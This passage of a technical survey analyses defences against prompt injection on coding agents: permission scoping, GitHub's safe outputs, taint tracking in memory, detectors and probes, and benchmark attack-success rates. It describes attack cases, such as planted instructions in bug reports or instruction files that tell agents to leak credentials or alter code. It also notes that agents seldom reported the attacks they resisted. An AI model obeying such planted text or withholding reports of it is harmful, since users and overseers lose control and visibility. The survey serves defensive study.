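*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) adapts the idea of deciding before reading to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, fixes the agent's permissions, rather than its steps, in advance. A model sees only the user's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness turns this prediction into a limit that nothing the agent reads later can raise.

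A lead agent then divides the work among helpers, and each helper gets only the permissions its part needs. In the leap-year task, one helper could run the tests but not edit source files, and another could edit the date parser. If the test output contained a planted instruction to change the code, the helper that read it would not have permission to edit the code.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, with instructions planted in project files or test output. Each setup had 75 runs:

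| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of blocked actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped, because the planted actions were ordinary project work that no general rule would forbid. A policy written for the task helped more, but it had to let every agent edit source code because one of them needed to. Giving each agent its own permissions reduced successful attacks from 33 to 3 without losing any repairs. It also increased the average time by 63%, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions.

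These were small projects, and Bouras and colleagues used only one model, Qwen3.5-Flash. CapScope also needs a sandbox, because a permitted test command can run any code in the project.

CapScope can still fail if planted text influences how the lead agent describes a helper's job, because the helper may then get a permission the attacker wanted. A similar risk arises if a helper summarises a hostile web page and the lead agent trusts the summary. In SPA, a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted, whichever model wrote it. Claude Code's auto mode offers weaker protection, because it only adds a warning to a suspicious report.

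### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub uses output quarantine in Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the design assumes an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. Suppose a workflow starts an agent whenever someone reports a bug, and a report about the leap-year problem arrives:

1. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub and a firewall that limits its internet access. Its GitHub and model credentials stay in separate containers.
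2. When the agent has a fix, it requests a pull request through a tool that only records the request. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
3. After the agent finishes, a detection job checks the request and the code for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious changes.
4. If the detection job finds nothing, another job with permission to write checks the request against the workflow's limits, cleans up the text and opens the pull request.

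GitHub calls these held requests "safe outputs". By default, a workflow that allows them can create one issue, one pull request and one comment per run, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. The cleanup removes hidden comments and links to unapproved sites. Removing hidden comments makes it harder for a misled agent to pass another agent instructions that people can't see.

The October version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires that the agent never have write permission or access to the credentials used for writing. This requirement would have made the Comment and Control attacks much harder, because the agents they targeted held secrets while processing text from strangers.

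Ordinary software enforces the permissions and numerical limits, so they don't depend on a model's judgement. The detection job is less certain, because by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says the workflow stops if the job finds a threat or fails to run, but the workflow's author can turn detection off. GitHub's documentation gives no miss rate or false alarm rate for the detection job.

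A held request can go through without a person seeing it. Workflow authors can let safe outputs publish comments automatically and, as an experimental feature, merge pull requests. Teams can instead require a reviewer's approval before the job with write access runs. Pull requests created through safe outputs don't start automated tests by default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, so reviewers can't assume that the tests have passed.

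GitHub acknowledges that an agent can still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" while staying within its limits. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a case, disclosed by Noma Security in July 2026, in which a public comment could expose data from private repositories. Giving the agent access to fewer private repositories would have helped, but limiting the number of comments would not, because the workflow was allowed to post the comment.

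GitHub also offers a form of input quarantine called integrity filtering. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter hides items from the agent based on their authors' relationship to the project and how far the items have been vetted. With a strict filter, the agent wouldn't see a stranger's report of the leap-year bug until someone the project trusts had vetted it. That is safer, but maintainers then have to do some of the work they wanted to automate.

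### Text that persists in memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and planted text can stay in those notes long after the agent has closed the page it came from. If the taint mark on that text disappears when the session ends, the agent will treat the notes as trustworthy in the next session.

Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent to save an invoice's details on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker supplied the account number, Tuesday's request looks normal but the money goes to the wrong account. SPA saves the details with their original labels and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of what is stored. When the plan runs, it retrieves the account number, which is still marked as untrusted.

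To test this, Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into several requests each. When an earlier step had saved something the agent needed, SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time with labels enforced. Enforcing labels still reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. When the researchers let the planner read the stored contents and didn't enforce labels, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. That isn't good evidence that stored text is safe, because the attacks weren't designed to exploit memory.

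GitHub keeps agents' saved notes in separate branches for four levels of trust. Each branch holds only notes written by runs at that level, which is meant to stop a less trusted run from leaving text for a more trusted one to use.

A project's instruction file can also act as memory, because agents load it at the start of every session and any contributor may be able to change it. All three successful attacks on CapScope used such a file. Teams should therefore review changes to instruction files at least as carefully as changes to code.

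## Detecting injected instructions

Many coding agents have no quarantine, so a stranger's bug report goes straight to the model that edits code and runs commands. Their developers can add an injection detector, mark untrusted text, or train the model to give such text less authority. These methods are easier to add than quarantine, but they all depend on a model's judgement and will sometimes fail.

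### What a detector receives and returns

In the leap-year task, a detector examines the bug report after the agent opens it but before the agent acts on it. It scores the text, usually between 0 and 1, and the system flags the report if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector with acceptable overall accuracy can still be unsuitable for real use if it blocks too many legitimate prompts.

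The designer of the system decides what happens to a flagged report:

| Response | If the report contains an attack | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model | The model still reads the planted instruction and may follow it | The agent carries on, perhaps more cautiously |
| Remove the text | The model never sees the instruction | The agent loses a genuine bug report |
| Block later actions | The model may be misled but can't do much | The agent can't finish some of its work |
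| Stop the session | The attack ends | A person has to restart the work |

Harsher responses, such as stopping the session, need a very low false alarm rate. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate that checks 300 harmless tool outputs in one turn would raise about three false alarms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. If the harness stopped the session at every alarm, the agent would rarely finish. Some systems therefore use a fast detector as a first filter and send whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate check.

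### Text classifiers and probes

A text classifier is a separate model, usually small, that developers train on examples of attacks and harmless text. It works with any agent because it needs only the text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers, which accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, so a long file has to be cut short or split.

Splitting a file increases false alarms if the system flags the whole file whenever it flags one piece. With a false alarm rate of *p* per piece and *N* pieces, the rate for the file is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a 1% rate per piece becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document split into 402 pieces. To keep the document's rate at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in 40,000. The formula assumes that errors on different pieces are independent, but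 with this many pieces, neighbouring ones must overlap heavily, so the true rate is probably below 98%, though still far above 1%.

A probe reads the agent model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) uses the activations at the last token before the agent's reply. A probe takes little extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. However, only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so customers using a closed model depend on the vendor to provide a probe.

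### Marking text and training the model

Developers can also help the model itself tell instructions from data. One way is to put markers around everything a tool returns, such as a bug report, to label it as outside content. A related method, called spotlighting, alters the untrusted text throughout, for example by encoding it.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested markers and other defences on five models working through a terminal. They chose tasks on which undefended agents were especially vulnerable, so only the differences between the rows below are informative:

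| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Standing instructions to ignore planted commands | 14.3% |
| Markers around tool outputs | 25.7% |
| Paraphrased tool outputs | 41.9% |
| General safety classifiers | About 44% |

The safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, were built to screen conversations for harmful content, which may explain their weak results. The comparison is approximate because most models were tested on fewer tasks with the first three defences than with the classifiers.

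Telling the model to ignore planted commands worked surprisingly well for such a simple measure, but its effect on ordinary work varied widely. It raised task completion by 42 percentage points for one Gemini model and lowered it by 17 points for a Gemma model. In Aljumaily and colleagues' comparison, a similar warning barely helped the smaller model. A team would have to test the warning on its own model before relying on it.

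Training can make a model more likely to respect these markers. StruQ puts the user's instruction and outside text in separate marked sections and trains the model to follow only the instruction section. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore commands in the data section. Vendors extend the same idea to their own standing instructions by training models to rank instructions by source.

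Unlike a detector, a model trained to resist injected instructions needs no threshold and raises no alarms. But coding agents have to follow some instructions they find in files, such as a project's formatting rules. A model that ignored every instruction in a file would be safer but would often do the work wrongly.

### The NCSC's argument against expecting a complete fix

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that detection, marking and training all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a model that has none. He therefore thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Programmers can rule out SQL injection completely, whereas detection and training only make a prompt injection attack less likely to work.

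David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of looking for a fix.

He mainly recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. He endorses a rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, an agent reading a stranger's bug report could do only what the stranger could do. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts. He advises distrusting any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Lists of forbidden phrases are a particularly weak defence, since an attacker can always reword the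 instruction.

The argument shows that these methods can't guarantee safety, but not that they fail often. A detector that stops most attacks is still useful if a sandbox limits the damage from the rest. But having a detector is a poor reason to give an agent production credentials it doesn't need.

### How Claude Code's input probe works

Claude Code's auto mode combines a probe on what the agent reads with the classifier that checks its actions. According to Anthropic, the probe runs on its servers and scans file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools. Suppose the leap-year bug report contains an instruction to send the project's credentials to an outside address:

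1. The agent asks to open the report, and the harness fetches it.
2. The probe scans the text before it enters the agent's context and flags it as a likely injection.
3. The system adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should keep to what the user asked for.
4. The model receives the warning and the full report, and continues the task.

The agent can therefore still use the error message in the report to fix the parser. Anthropic described the same response in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. Anthropic doesn't explain why it leaves the text in, but the likely reason is that a false alarm does little harm if it only adds a warning, whereas an agent could fail at ordinary tasks if it lost every flagged file.

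The weakness of this design is that the warning is just more text in the same prompt, so it works only if the model gives it more weight than the planted instruction. An attack can therefore succeed even if the probe catches it, and the model may ignore a planted instruction that the probe missed.

If the agent tries to send the credentials, the action classifier makes a separate decision without seeing the bug report, so the two checks can fail on different cases. The probe may miss an unusually worded instruction, but the classifier can still block the obviously dangerous command it leads to. The classifier may misjudge a deletion that resembles the user's request, but the probe may already have flagged the text that prompted the deletion.

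### When miss rates can be multiplied

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026, says that the two layers, a probe and a classifier, "fail independently" because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. Acting at different points does not establish that their failures are statistically independent. That would require the classifier to be no more likely to miss an attack the probe missed than one the probe caught.

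The share of attacks that both layers miss equals the probe's miss rate multiplied by the classifier's miss rate *on the attacks the probe missed*. The classifier's overall miss rate can replace the last figure only if the failures are independent. In the invented example below, each layer misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and either layer can stop an attack by itself:

| Relationship between the failures (invented numbers) | Attacks missed by both |
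|---|---|
| The layers never miss the same attack | 0 |
| The failures are independent | 10 |
| The classifier misses half of what the probe misses | 50 |
| The layers miss exactly the same attacks | 100 |

The combined miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 10%, even though each layer misses 10% of attacks on its own. Failures can also overlap because some attacks are harder than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each layer misses 1% of 500 easy attacks and 19% of 500 hard ones, which is still 10% overall. Even if the layers' failures are independent within each group, together they would miss about 18 attacks, nearly all of them hard, instead of the 10 expected if failures were independent across all 1,000.

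The probe and the classifier can both miss the same attack, for example when the user pastes an injected instruction into the prompt. The probe scans only tool outputs, so it doesn't examine the pasted text. The classifier reads the user's messages but treats them as evidence of what the user wants. Anthropic's phishing exercise relied on a prompt of this kind.

Anthropic's tests suggest that a probe's benefit depends on the model it protects. In one set of coding tests with 8,000 attack attempts per model, probes cut successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.8 from about 562 to 167, but against Claude Mythos 5 only from about 36 to 33. If the probes' failures were unrelated to the models' failures, the probes should have stopped a similar share of the successful attacks in both cases. The Mythos counts are small, but the difference is a good reason not to assume that a probe that works well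 with one model will work as well with another.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Detectors often learn features that accompany attacks in their training data. Kale and Vishwanath found that a simple formula could score 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test for probes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The formula used only text lengths and position in the conversation, not the model's activations or the content of the text.

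They then built harder tests on six open models. A "clean twin" was the same point in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" kept the attack's formatting but replaced its request with a harmless notice. They also planted harmless instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Finally, they retrained the probe with clean twins and look-alikes among its harmless examples. The table shows the median share that each probe flagged in applications it had been trained on:

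| Text | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 98% | 96% |

Retraining the probe on better data removed most of the false alarms, and the probe still caught nearly as many attacks. In applications that were not in its training data, the retrained probe still raised few false alarms, but it caught only 58% of the attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

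A coding agent can easily encounter harmless text that looks like an injection. A security report may quote one, and the test files for an injection detector will contain dozens. If a user asks the agent to fix that detector, an alarm on the test files doesn't help the agent.

Detectors can also miss a planted instruction that looks like ordinary project guidance. Projects are full of legitimate instructions about running tests or installing tools, and the wording may not reveal that an attacker wrote one of them. Whether it is an injection depends partly on what the user asked for, which most detectors aren't given. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool output. At a 1% false alarm rate, the models caught 54% to 78% of injections in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised detectors. Adding the request to one small detector's input made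 it catch fewer injections at that false alarm rate, though its developers hadn't documented that use.

### What newer detectors achieve

Liu cites 2025 research by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated defences that had done well against fixed sets of attacks. Liu's own tests use fixed attacks, so the detection rates below are best read as upper limits. The table gives each detector's false alarm rate at its default threshold, then the share of injections it caught when Liu set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on each benchmark. Besides AgentDojo, Liu used τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and BIPIA, which contains emails, tables and code-repair questions.

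| Detector | False alarms: AgentDojo / τ-bench | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% / 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% / 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% / 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% / 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

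The two 2026 detectors are clearly better for agents than the older ones. If every alarm stopped the task, ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, while Horizon-Labs would have interrupted none.

PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples, so its excellent BIPIA score is little evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. Its training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs' training data included instructions planted in documents and tool responses, which probably helped it more than memorising particular attacks would have.

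Neither AgentDojo nor τ-bench tests coding, and files from software projects cause false alarms of a different kind. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless excerpts from README files, the introductory pages of code projects. Removing the formatting code reduced the rate to 5.6%. Liu recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, which a team can do without collecting attacks.

Probes have improved too. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications. Their retrained probe then caught a median 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. In new applications, the retrained probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. When they set the threshold on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe did better, catching 87% compared with 74%. The retrained probe is therefore a safer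 choice for a product it was trained on than for a new one.

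## Measuring how often prompt injection succeeds

To measure how well a model and its controls work together, testers attack a working agent and count how often the attack achieves the attacker's goal. A detector's miss rate measures only one part of the agent's defences. Published attack success rates range from 0% to above 85%, so a rate means little without a description of the test.

### How a test works

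*CodeIPI*, a small test for coding agents in Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests, has 45 cases. Each gives the agent a legitimate task, such as fixing a bug so that a test passes. In 35 cases, the designers also planted an instruction where the agent is likely to look, such as the bug report, a code comment or a README file. The other 10 contain no attack and test whether the agent refuses harmless work.

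A test also needs a rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. CodeIPI's attacks try to leak data, run an unwanted command or make a change that outlasts the session. Ordinary software detects these by checking for fake secrets in the agent's output, a unique marker in its tool calls, and new or altered setup files. The agent has no internet access, so leaked data can't reach anyone, but CodeIPI still counts the attempt as a successful attack.

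An agent passes an attacked case only if it resists the instruction and also finishes the task. The results for five older models show why the second condition matters:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded (of 35) | Tasks completed | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 (31.4%) | 100% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 (11.4%) | 100% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5 (14.3%) | 73.3% | 62.2% |
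| GPT-4.1 | 1 (2.9%) | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 (14.3%) | 44.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o-mini finished fewer than half of its tasks, which may explain why it looks much safer than Claude Sonnet 4 in the first column. An agent that stops early may never open the file that contains the attack, or may be unable to carry out the attack.

All five models had a standing instruction to resist injections, so these aren't the rates for undefended models. The rates may also be too low, because the check for leaks did not examine the output of tools, and 15 of the 35 attacks aimed to cause a leak. Inspect Evals corrected the check five days after publishing the rates. The small number of attacks also makes the rates imprecise. GPT-4.1 failed once, and the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 15%.

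The models rarely reported the attacks they resisted. Among the four larger models, Inspect Evals found one case in 140 in which the agent pointed out the planted instruction. A user who relied on the agent's own reports would therefore learn of almost no attempted attacks.

Earlier tests were less like real work. According to Nguyen and colleagues, BIPIA added hostile text to a prompt, and InjecAgent simulated a single tool call. In AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark used to test CaMeL and SPA, an agent could take several steps. But it had only a fixed set of tools for each simulated application, whereas a coding agent with a shell can run almost any command.

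INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues' own test, gives the agent a real shell inside a container. It combines 40 tasks with 56 attacks, running each attack only on tasks where it fits. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without defences, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, based on a language model's reading of the record of each run. The average was 15.4% when measured by software that looked for traces of an attack, such as changed credentials.

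The choice of scorer can change the ranking of models. For GPT-5.4, the language model scorer counted 12.6% of attacks as successful, while the software scorer counted 19.6%. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the language model scorer with human judges, it tended to miss successful attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the test, 3.2%, but many of its runs ended early because they reached a spending limit. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn against treating its score as evidence of robustness.

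An attack can succeed even when the agent completes the user's task. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, even though 26.3% of attacks on it succeeded. It often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step and did both jobs. A developer who got back a working date parser from such a run would have little reason to suspect an attack.

### The same model in different settings

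Anthropic's February 2026 prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, where the model works by looking at a screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

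Prompt injection can succeed in coding tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a coding test in which 7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 may be worse than Opus 4.6 at resisting attacks in code, but it seems more likely that the test used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios.

The July card tests several models in three settings. A scenario is one task with one attacker's goal, and it counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in the browser. These results are for models that reason before acting, without added safeguards:

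| Model | Coding: attempts / scenarios | Computer use: attempts / scenarios | Browser: attempts / scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 13 of 40 | 0.54% / 1 of 14 | 3.70% / 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 7 of 40 | 2.25% / 4 of 14 | 0.93% / 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 8 of 40 | 0.82% / 4 of 14 | 29.7% / 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 23 of 40 | 7.14% / 7 of 14 | 31.5% / 81 of 129 |

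Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding, but attempts in the browser were eight times as likely to succeed against it. A coding agent that also operates a browser therefore needs tests in both settings. The choice of unit matters as much. Attackers succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts against Opus 5, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%) at least once.

Even in one repository, the risk depends on what the user asks for. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on projects containing poisoned files. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time when the user asked for a bug fix and 14.8% for a feature fix. They were up to 4.5 times as successful when the user asked the agent to run the tests. An agent fixing a bug chooses which files to inspect and change, so it is less likely to run a poisoned one directly. Vague requests also lowered the success rate, apparently because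 the agent explored the project more thoroughly and noticed the poisoned files.

The harness also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in INFUSE's simple harness and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex with the same models and tasks. Only 102, or 22%, worked again.

The 78% figure may overstate the share of attacks that the two products stop. INFUSE ran each combination once, and an attack chosen because it worked once will sometimes fail on a second try under identical conditions. GPT-4o-mini also accounted for more than half of the repeated attacks, and it completed only 14% to 21% of the users' tasks in the new harnesses, so some of the attacks may have failed because the model could do little there.

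### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This formula would let a developer turn a single-attempt rate into the risk from a persistent attacker, but it fits the published results badly:

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
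|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7, general agent tasks | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The Opus 4.7 figures come from Anthropic, which used a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. They may agree with the formula after all, because Anthropic rounded the single-attempt rate. If the true rate is between 0.05% and 0.15%, the formula gives a success rate of 5% to 14% after 100 attempts.

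Rounding can't explain the other gaps. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts 86% after 10 attempts, more than the 78.6% the attackers achieved in 200. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%, so the figure is probably a share of scenarios. Suppose attackers had no chance in three scenarios and a 22.7% chance per attempt in each of the other 11. The average chance per attempt would be 17.8%, and 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed in all 11 and in none of the other three.

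Opus 5's computer-use result is an extreme case, with about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeding, all in one of the 14 scenarios. A user working in that scenario would have faced a risk of more than 7% per attempt, but another 200 attempts across the other 13 might all have failed.

Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who changes an attack after each failure may have a better chance on the 50th attempt than on the first, so a rate from first attempts can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. The formula accounts for neither effect, so a developer who wants to know the risk after 100 attempts needs a test with 100 attempts.

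This also matters when one planted text reaches many users. Anthropic warns in its card that such a text can affect any agent that processes it. Suppose 1,000 agents read the same hostile page and the average success rate is 0.2%. If each agent independently had a 0.2% chance of following the instruction, about two would follow it. But the same average could come from 500 different attacks, of which one works on nearly every agent and the others never work. If the page contained the attack that works, nearly all 1,000 agents would follow it. The average success rate can't distinguish these cases because it is 0.2% in both.

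Anthropic also calls its tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks discovery with each attempt. But in the coding test, the attacker practised on earlier models and then used what it learned against the new ones. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might have a success rate above 0.56%.

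### Comparing models from different companies

The July card also has results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Competitors attacked leading models in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

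| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Decoder reports the Fable 5 figure from the same benchmark. On a single attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol. Applying the formula to Sol's 3.1% gives 38% after 15 attempts, almost twice the observed rate, so attempts weren't independent here either.

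Anthropic ran the Claude models without added safeguards but reached the other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any difference this made should have favoured the other models. However, the set of attacks was fixed, and Anthropic published the comparison. The results are good evidence that Claude models resisted these attacks better, but weaker evidence of how well each model would resist an attacker who focused on that model.

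The other companies' own reports give outsiders less to compare. VentureBeat found in February that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but not success rates by setting or number of attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 reported improvements over earlier models without absolute rates. OpenAI later published injection results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few direct attacks succeeded, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. These indirect attacks matter more for coding agents.

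Since these tests, OpenAI has published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. The July rates don't apply to these newer models. In Anthropic's browser test, the rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, but Mythos 5 did hardly any better than Opus 4.8 despite being more capable.

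### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack Claude Code and Codex under the same conditions. The testers used 72 indirect injection scenarios and ran each one 10 times against each setup. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic published these results in August 2026:

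| Setup | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Full Access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

Attacks that never succeed in a test may still have a true success rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. This equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*. With no successes in 720 independent attempts, the upper bound is about 0.4%.

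But the testers reused the same 72 scenarios. If an attack that fails once in a scenario nearly always fails there, the other nine attempts add almost no information. Counting only the 72 scenarios as independent gives an upper bound of about 4%. The right bound probably lies between the two calculations, and 4% is the safer figure for new scenarios. Testing three Claude models doesn't lower that bound much, because all three faced the same scenarios.

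In CodeIPI, no model refused any of the 10 harmless tasks. By the same calculation, a test this small cannot rule out a true refusal rate of up to 26% for any one of those models.

Both bounds also depend on future attacks resembling the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models in the results. It's unclear how this affects the comparison. Attacks designed for one Claude model might transfer more easily to its successors than to an OpenAI model, which would make Claude's result more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained the newer models to resist the weaknesses of Opus 4.7. No model in the results faced attacks optimised specifically for that model, so the zeros are weak evidence of how well any of them would resist an attacker who practises on auto mode.

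The test provides even less evidence of how much auto mode contributed. Most of the protection came from the Claude models, which resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode, where there is no approver. The average success rate in that mode was 0.09%, which would be 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. If auto mode had no effect and the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of no successes in another 2,160 attempts.

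Anthropic's browser test is better evidence for auto mode, because some of the models tested were easy to attack. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and 81 against Opus 4.8. With auto mode, they succeeded in none against Mythos 5 and one against Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and did so in Claude Cowork instead of Claude Code.

The Trajectory Labs results are better evidence for Codex's controls than for Claude Code's. Moving from Full Access to Auto-review cut the success rate against Sol by about 69%. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so this reduction can't be credited to the reviewer alone.

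Several features of the test limit the comparison between companies. Anthropic paid for it and had an interest in the result, though Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic the scenarios. The testers gave both products the same basic browser tools and left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic reports higher attack success rates against OpenAI's models on browser tasks, but OpenAI's extension might have stopped some of those attacks. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement of the underlying models, not of every safeguard a customer might have.

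Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before the results appeared, so the 5.83% figure may already have been out of date by then.

Even so, sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Claude and Sol. The 42 successful attacks on Sol must have come from at least 5 of the 72 scenarios, since each scenario was attempted 10 times, and the Gray Swan benchmark found a difference in the same direction. The Claude models of July 2026 seem to have resisted these kinds of attack better than Sol did. But the result doesn't prove that prompt injection no longer works on Claude Code.

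### Why IssueTrojanBench found a much higher rate

Singh, Yang and Chen's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop and found that 66.5% of malicious requests got past every safeguard. In the test, a developer asks the agent to deal with a GitHub issue that contains or links to a harmful request. Singh and colleagues made 696 variants and tried each on six combinations of agent and model. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* reports 2,776 unsafe actions in 4,176 runs.

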